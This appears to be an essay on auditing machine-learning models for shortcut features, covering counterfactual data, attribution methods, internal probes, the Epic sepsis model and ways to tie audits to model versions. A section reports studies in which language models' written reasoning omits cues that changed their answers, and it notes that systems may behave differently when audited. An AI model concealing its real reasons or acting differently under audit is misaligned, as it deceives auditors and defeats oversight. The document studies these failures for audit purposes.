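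In a model audit, much of this argument is about what to call the result. Swapping names shows whether the software relies on names, whichever theory of race is right. Suppose the swap has no effect, but replacing Howard with a comparable university raises the score by eight points. Two auditors could agree on these measurements and still disagree about whether they show racial discrimination, because only one of them counts the university as part of race. The report should state exactly which words were changed and how much the score changed, and it should not call the result "the effect of race" without listing the traits it covers.

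### Retraining on edited copies

The best-known experiment with augmentation in text comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Its edits are the opposite of the ones above. Paid workers changed only what made a film review positive or negative, so that the correct answer flipped. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

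The word "horror" predicted a negative review in the original data. After workers edited the reviews, each horror review appears twice, once with each label, so the word no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues call such a link spurious because it comes from confounding rather than a causal path. The method is attractive because nobody has to suspect "horror" in advance; the workers only need to know what makes a review favourable.

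A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews got 79% right on original test reviews and 56% on revised ones. Training on both original and revised reviews raised these figures to about 82% and 92%. However, the same group of workers revised the training and test reviews, and BERT could distinguish revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, so some of the improvement may reflect the workers' habits. Amazon product reviews are a fairer test, and on these the network's accuracy was 83% when trained with the revised reviews and 66% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews. The workers also edited sentence pairs for an inference task, which reduced a network's accuracy when it was given only the second sentence. The whole project cost $10,778.

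Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why counterfactual data augmentation can backfire. Any feature that workers leave unchanged appears equally often with each label, so it looks useless even if it matters. In their example, a sentence about two children eating pizza is paired with the claim that two children are eating something. A worker makes the claim false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because "two" now appears once with each label, a model can learn to ignore it and may then miss the contradiction if a later claim says "three children".

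In a simplified model where the meaningful and spurious features are equally predictive, Joshi and He prove that augmentation does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the meaningful signal. They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples with different kinds of edit and measured its accuracy on each kind.

| Training data | Test: one word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
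|---|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| With word replacements | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| With insertions | 68% | 79% | 55% |

In each case, the model improved on the kind of edit it was trained on and got worse on the other two. A developer who tested only that kind of edit would report a success.

The edited data also strengthened a known shortcut. Workers often made a sentence contradict another by adding a word like "not", so negation predicted contradiction even more reliably. On test items where negation was misleading, accuracy was 50% with edited training data and 58% with the same amount of ordinary data. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem in images, where reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

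Using more kinds of edit helped, but collecting more edits of the same kind did not. On text from a new source, edited inference data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Stronger models also benefited less. Augmentation left BERT's accuracy on the new source almost unchanged, at 60%, and lowered RoBERTa's from 74% to 70%.

Language models have since made edits much cheaper to produce, but the results are still mixed. In one of the more encouraging results, the method in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) raised accuracy by 12% for the worst-served group in a bird-recognition task with misleading backgrounds. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits written by language models made inference models less robust in English and more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*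 (2026) follows the advice to vary the edits, using seven kinds for inference that target cues such as negation, length and shared words. *COFFEQA* (October 2026) noted that few researchers had studied augmentation for training large language models, so a company that trains one this way has little published evidence to rely on.

A record of augmentation, like a record of invariant risk minimization, therefore shows only what the developer tried. Suppose a company swaps the hospital markers on 50,000 training X-rays and documents every swap. The model may well stop relying on the marker but switch to another sign of the hospital, such as contrast or sharpness. The company's records would be the same whether or not this happened, so someone has to test the retrained model on kinds of edits the developer did not use.

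For this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava used their edited examples only for testing. For training, they used their rules to rebalance ordinary data. The most effective version of this rebalancing raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on a separate test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 1.2 points.

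## Attribution methods and inspection of the model's internals

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a chest tube or a hospital marker by erasing it from the image, but only after somebody has thought of that feature. Attribution methods can suggest features to test. They assign each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction, so if the corner of an X-ray gets a large share, the auditor can test what appears there. Researchers also look for candidate features inside the model and in language models' written explanations of their decisions.

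### Heat maps and Shapley values

For images, attribution methods usually produce a heat map (also called a saliency map), which colours each pixel by its share of the credit for the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, into pixel shares that add up to the output.

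For tables of named features, the best-known method is the Shapley value, which dates from a 1953 paper on games with several players. The software package SHAP applies it to predictive models. Imagine revealing the features of a case one at a time and noting how much the model's expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order:

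*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*T*|! × (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *T* of features that excludes feature *i*. |*T*| is the number of features in *T*, and *v*(*T*) is the expected output when the auditor knows only those features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *T* come before *i*.

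The formula does not specify what to assume about the features that are still hidden. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model's output equals its first input, x1, and a second input, x2, always has the same value as x1. Each is 1 half the time, and the auditor wants to explain the output for a case where both are 1. The interventional convention fills in a hidden feature with a value drawn at random from all the records, while the conditional convention draws only from records that match the known features.

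| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowing only x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional convention, whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, because knowing its value reveals the other's. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. Under the interventional convention, x2 never changes the model's output, so x1 gets the full 0.5.

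An auditor could report either result for the same model, and both would be correct Shapley values. Suppose x1 is the hospital marker and x2 is a lung shadow that happens to accompany it in every record. The model uses only the marker, yet the conditional convention assigns half the attribution to the lung shadow.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional convention because it matches what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. SHAP's designers had preferred the conditional convention in theory and used the interventional one as an approximation that was easier to compute, so on this view the software was already computing the right values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends both conventions, each in its proper context. For example, an investigator looking for proxies might want to know that a lender's model could get the same information from race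 as from postcode, even if it never uses race. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, because conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, and interventional values test the model on combinations it has never seen, such as the 17-year-old with 30 years of driving experience.

The two conventions agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that people can deliberately make attributions misleading.

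A feature can have a small Shapley value and still have a large effect, even when the features are independent. Suppose a model adds one point for a marker, which is on 90% of X-rays, and one point for a lung shadow, which is on 10%. For an X-ray with both, the marker gets 0.1 and the shadow gets 0.9, because Shapley values divide up the difference between this X-ray's score and the average score. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar example and find the result sensible, and I agree that it is sensible as an explanation of that difference. But removing either feature would lower the score by one point, so a regulator would be wrong to conclude from the 0.1 that the model hardly relies on the marker.

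### A source tag on pictures of horses

The "Clever Hans effect" is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, careful examination found that Hans was responding to subtle changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, also found a model that relied on a spurious feature, in this case to recognise horses. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well. For one horse picture, the neural network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older model's was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a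 tag giving the source of the photograph.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and pictures of other things did not. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model classified it as a horse instead of a car.

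Examining heat maps one by one is slow, so the team also wrote a program that groups them by similar patterns. For horses, it found four groups: horses with riders, wooden hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people inspecting the maps by hand had missed. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of rectangular ones, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

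The heat maps succeeded in pointing to problems that nobody had suspected. But the tag was easy to spot because it was small, visible and far from the horse. Contrast and sharpness, which can also reveal the source of an X-ray, are spread over the whole image, so a heat map has no specific area to highlight. In both cases, the proof came from changing the image.

### When nobody knows what to look for

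Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help someone detect a model's reliance on a spurious feature they did not already know about. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then used three families of explanation to compare the models that learned to rely on these artifacts with clean models.

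- Feature attribution produces heat maps, and they tried four kinds.
- Concept activation starts with a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", and measures how strongly a prediction depends on it.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

To test the heat maps, the researchers first gave the models images with the tag and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and above 0.75 means high. A useful method would score high for the models that rely on the tag and low for the clean ones.

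| Kind of heat map | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, clean model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient maps from clean models looked like slightly stronger evidence of reliance on the tag than those from models that used it. An auditor with only these maps might accuse the wrong company. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

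An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also have only untagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps that clean and tag-reliant models produced for such images, and concluded that the maps would not alert the auditor. The similarity scores support that conclusion better for guided backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75) than for the other three methods (0.32 to 0.42). The researchers class scores in the lower range as weak similarity, so those three methods' maps did differ between the models. But an auditor would need a clean model to see the difference, and would then have to work out what it meant.

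Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur. Scores for other concepts did not reveal that the model relied on an artifact. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. Training-point ranking placed more tagged images at the top of the list when the model relied on the tag, but this helps only someone who knows to look for tags.

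The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for models that relied on an artifact:

| Explanation shown | People not warned about artifacts | People warned about artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
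| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but the only group that rejected the defective models had both a warning and a method that tests for a named concept. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since training-point ranking also lowered the median rating for clean models from 4 to 3 among people without a warning. Heat maps did a little better, with medians of 4 for clean models and 3 for defective ones, but a rating of 3 ("maybe") would not stop many deployments.

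### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain plenty of evidence but people are bad at reading it. They used a second model instead of a human reader to predict from an explanation whether the first model relied on an artifact.

For each artifact, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated shapes. A second model learned to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it remained at least 98% accurate even for images that did not contain the artifact and belonged to an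 unrelated class, although people can see nothing suspicious in those maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simple test on artificial heat maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for detecting a known artifact, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The scale evidently depends a lot on the images, which is a good reason to give the user study more weight.

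The reply is right that the information exists, but it does not yet give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The second model had already been given explanations from 70 models that relied on the artifact it had to detect. An auditor with 70 models known to rely on a hospital marker would already know about the marker. Regulators could perhaps build such collections for common shortcuts and screen new models against them, if the results carry over from coloured shapes to X-rays.

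### What attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to answer the auditor's question. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

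The problem is easy to see with a single feature. Suppose two models use only the contrast of an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the auditor wants to explain each model's output for an X-ray with a contrast of 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output as contrast goes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Stays at 0.8 | Rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Output at 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average output for the comparison X-rays | 0.3 | 0.5 |
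| Credit to contrast | 0.5 | 0 |

Contrast gets a lot of credit in model A, where adjusting it a little has no effect, and none in model B, where the same adjustment could reverse the diagnosis. The credit depends on the comparison X-rays, which may be very different from the X-ray being explained.

According to the theorem, such pairs always exist if the model can represent enough different functions, as ordinary neural networks can. For any behaviour near the case in question and any amount of credit, some model has both. If a rule accuses or clears models using only their attributions, its lowest chance of accusing a guilty model and its lowest chance of clearing an innocent one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

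This describes the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that companies actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to chance. The image experiment judged single pixels, which limits what it shows about heat maps. A heat map can rank pixels poorly and still highlight the right corner of the image, as it did for the horses.

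The theorem also does not rule out several methods. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. An auditor can also change a feature many times and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixels do. With about 20,000 queries, the auditor would detect such a model more than 90% of the time and never flag one that ignores the pixels. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five queries. An auditor who already suspects a particular feature is therefore better off testing it directly.

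*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that credits for single features cannot describe even some very simple models when the features are correlated. It proposes crediting groups of features instead, which would suit an auditor who cares about a whole marker rather than its 400 separate pixels.

### Finding a concept inside a model

An auditor with access to the model's internal values can look for a concept there, usually with a probe. Brown and colleagues' probe, for example, was a simple predictor that recovered patients' age from the internal values of chest X-ray models.

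Experiments have suggested that a model may contain information that it hardly uses. Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, one for a lung shadow and one for the patient's age, and its output is twice the first plus zero times the second. A probe could read the patient's age perfectly, although age has no effect on the output.

To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor can remove it and see what happens, which researchers call ablation. The calculation is the same as for an edited X-ray, except that the edit happens inside the model:

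effect = *m*(*x*, with *a* set to *a*′) − *m*(*x*)

Here *m*(*x*) is the output for input *x*, *a* is an internal value, and *a*′ is its replacement, such as zero or the average over many inputs. In the toy network, replacing the number for the shadow has an effect, but replacing the number for age has none.

In a real network, a single internal value rarely has a single meaning. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a network's internal values as a combination of many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. People found these features much easier to interpret than the raw values. The researchers then estimated which features had the largest effect on the output.

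They tried this on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

Marks and colleagues found 67 internal features that mattered to the classifier's decisions. They looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted female-associated words. They then removed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

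| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer follows gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After the removal, its answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance, and after retraining it was about as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. That would be valuable in medicine, where all the positive cases sometimes come from one hospital. Removing 55 raw internal numbers worked much less well, reaching 75.5% accuracy, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

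Auditors would face a harder job. Reading 67 features is feasible, but a large model might have thousands that matter, and it is harder to judge whether a texture in an X-ray is clinically relevant than to judge the relevance of a feature for words like "she". The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the internal values, and the missing part could include a shortcut. Removing a feature, like blacking out the lungs in an X-ray, can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

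Researchers have since applied the idea to decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites Karvonen and Marks (2025), who confirmed that language models' internal representations of demographic traits drive biases like those found in automated hiring. An auditor could not repeat such an experiment through a website because it requires access to the model's internal values.

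### Do language models name the cues that moved them?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it may be a much easier way to learn what they rely on, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it names the things that influenced the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, deciding on job candidates, loans or university admissions. Like UNMASK, their program uses a language model to suggest features that might matter and to write paired versions of each case. It then checks whether the decisions differ and whether the written reasoning cites the feature as a reason. A feature counts as an unstated influence if it shifts the decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

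In one test, the program added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications and left the financial details unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs of applications where the decision changed. In one such pair, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were identical.

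In hiring decisions, the program found unstated effects of gender in five of the seven models, and of names associated with Black people also in five. The effects were typically 3 to 5 points and favoured women and Black candidates. The program also found influences that few auditors would have thought to check, such as Spanish fluency in a job that did not require it and the formality of a loan application.

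Some of these findings are uncertain. A third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and an edit meant to change one feature may change another. A separate check removed 42% of the suggested features for that reason, but the check was imperfect. The program did well on models with known biases. It detected 34 of 40 cases in which researchers had secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise something, and it never reported a bias as hidden when the model disclosed it.

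Models also differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But mentioning a feature doesn't prove that it influenced the decision either, since Grok sometimes brought up an applicant's background to call it irrelevant to the loan.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured faithfulness more directly in 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark suggesting which answer the user preferred. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

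| Model or hint | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% |
| Hints about the user's opinion, all 12 models | 53.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency, all 12 models | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in an earlier study | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in an earlier study | 39% |

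The rates depend partly on who does the scoring. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates depend even more on where the auditor looks. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning and about 28.6% of the final answers. A company that shows its customers and auditors only the final answer therefore withholds most of the useful evidence.

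Even at the best rate, one changed answer in ten lacks an honest explanation, and the auditor cannot tell from the text which one. The rate also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is discouraging because shortcuts are helpful hints, at least on the training data.

These studies cover models released by early 2026, and buyers can learn little about newer ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. Outsiders can run some of these tests. Mayne and colleagues, for example, tested 18 frontier models.

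### From suspects to evidence

Heat maps, probes and written reasons are most useful at the start of an investigation. Suppose an auditor examines 100 X-ray models, of which 20 rely on a hospital tag. Heat maps flag 16 of those 20, but also 32 of the other 80. Only a third of the 48 flagged models rely on the tag, so it would be reckless to publish the list, but the auditor now has a specific feature to test. Removing the tag from some real X-rays and adding it to others would soon show which of the flagged models rely on it.

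The other four models that rely on the tag have unremarkable heat maps, so a company should get no credit for submitting such a map. To catch these models, the auditor would have to test every model for reliance on the tag, including the 52 whose heat maps raised no suspicion. That is practical once the first few cases have shown that tags are a problem. If none of the heat maps had raised suspicion, the auditor would have needed another way to identify features to test, such as results from a new hospital or advice from a radiographer who knows which machines print tags.

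## Testing the system that is actually in use

Suppose one of those X-ray models relies on the hospital tag, and adding the tag raises a patient's score from 0.42 to 0.49. If the hospital's software sends an alert at 0.50, the tag makes no difference to this patient. If the hospital later lowers the threshold to 0.45, the tag triggers an alert, although the model hasn't changed. If the software crops the edges of every image first, the tag never reaches the model. A radiologist who reviews the alerts may override the unfounded ones, or may be too busy to.

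An auditor can reach correct conclusions about a model file that don't hold for the system used in patient care. The conclusions can also stop applying if the developer updates the model after the audit or the hospital starts treating different patients.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's IHPI in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

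Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order predicts sepsis because a doctor already suspects an infection, so, like the chest tube, it helps least with patients whose condition nobody has noticed yet.

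Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, and its AUCs roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

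| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would miss more than 40% of the cases there. The AUC does not reflect this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The AUC also leaves out the cases in the last row, for which the model had no reliable score in time.

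All four health systems had adjusted the model before switching it on, so the study in effect tested four models, and a fifth hospital cannot learn from it how the unadjusted one performs. The labels may also depend on the alerts. A case counted as sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help the case meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the launch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

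By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. A hospital could not use an audit report on "Epic's sepsis model" without knowing which version the auditor had tested.

### What each level of access allows

How much an auditor can find out depends partly on what the company hands over.

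| Access | Tests that become possible | Conclusions that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Edited pairs; X-rays without lungs | How often the model is wrong; reliance on features nobody thought to edit |
| Queries and labelled cases | Accuracy by site, period and scanner; special cases, such as treated patients who still have a chest tube | Accuracy in places the cases do not represent; where a shortcut came from |
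| Training data | Training new models on partial inputs; checking where the cases and labels came from | Whether the deployed model uses a shortcut found in the data, unless the auditor can also query it |
| Weights (the model's internal numbers) | Gradients, probes and removal of internal features | Why a feature predicts the outcome; whether the company is running this copy |
| Ability to retrain | Comparing models with and without a feature; testing many random seeds | How the deployed version behaves, since it is only one of the possible results |

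Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries also don't let the auditor separate the model's effects from those of the filters around it, and they reveal little about the cause of any fault. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the weights and what they call "outside-the-box" information: training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

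When auditors investigate shortcuts, the developer's records matter more than the weights. Auditors can test a suspected feature, such as the hospital tag, with queries alone. But to learn why the tag predicts pneumonia, they might need records of how the developer collected the X-rays, because they cannot learn this from the weights.

Auditors can also learn more from queries when they know how the features are connected. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) describes a lender that must stop using applicants' precise location. Changing only the location doesn't affect the model's prediction, but moving house also changes an applicant's commuting distance, which the model still uses. The paper's method changes the location, recalculates every feature the auditor has listed as depending on it, and then queries the model. In tests on models that were supposed to have forgotten a feature, the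 method correctly identified which of two models the feature still influenced more 92% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 71% for existing checks. Someone who understands the data has to supply the list of dependencies.

Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, training data may contain patients' records, and inspections take up staff time. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat queries as the minimum access an auditor needs, and point out that queries work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would match the access to the audit's question and weigh it against intellectual property, security and privacy.

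Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use a model's weights without taking a copy. An auditor could write tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. They think auditors may be a smaller leak risk than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to hire. They concede that some test results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that nobody has designed an interface that is flexible and secure enough. Their proposals address the worry about trade secrets better than the one about cost. A secure room makes sense for a model used in 700 hospitals, but probably not for one that a single clinic built for itself.

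### Tying a finding to a version

A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash, so if the auditor's report includes the hash, anyone with the file can later check that it is the one that was audited. The report should also include hashes of the preprocessing code, the settings and any prompt, because a change such as lowering the alert threshold can alter the system's output without changing the weights.

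Customers who access a model over the internet never have its file, and usually have only its name to identify it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analysed 11,600 responses from each of six OpenAI model names over two months in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Each response carried a code meant to identify the configuration behind it. One dated version, which customers would assume was fixed, returned 37 different codes, and another returned 163. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes cover, so customers cannot tell whether a new code means that the model changed or only that different hardware handled the request.

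Behaviour can change under a fixed name too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. One date-stamped model was still available a year later, and Facchini sent it the same prompts. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, for reasons Facchini could not identify. The other three models from the original audit were no longer available in the same way. An audit is valid for up to a year under New York's hiring law, but the providers gave at most six months' notice of changes. Every model in the study favoured elite graduates, though, so a warning about that bias would still have applied after the original models were replaced.

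Auditors can check the version in use by running a random sample of past cases from the company's log through the audited copy and comparing the decisions. If another version had made 2% of the decisions, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them, but the auditor would notice only if the two versions disagreed about it. The log can also show how often staff overrode the system, and for which patients. Sampling ordinary decisions also helps because a system may behave differently when it is being audited.

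Chatbots are harder to check because their answers vary from one run to the next. When a provider switched 10% of its responses to another model, the method in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected the switch 33% to 100% of the time using 200 queries, depending on the models and prompts.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a processor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that even the computer's operating system cannot read what is in this area, and that the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificate. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this technology to build an audit in *Attestable Audits*.

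1. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
2. The protected area runs the test and publishes a signed record with hashes of the model, the test and the result.
3. When the model goes into use, another protected area checks its hash and refuses to run it if the hash does not match. Each answer comes with a signed link to the audit.

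Users have to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

Their design also lets a developer submit a compressed copy for audit and then deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from it. An auditor looking for shortcuts should refuse this, because the copy may respond differently from the full model, just as D'Amour and colleagues' near-identical models responded differently from one another.

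### Proofs that a committed model gave the answer

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer from a particular input.

Such a proof rules out only a secret substitution, so the model that reads nothing but the hospital marker would always pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that such proofs do not check how the developer obtained the weights.

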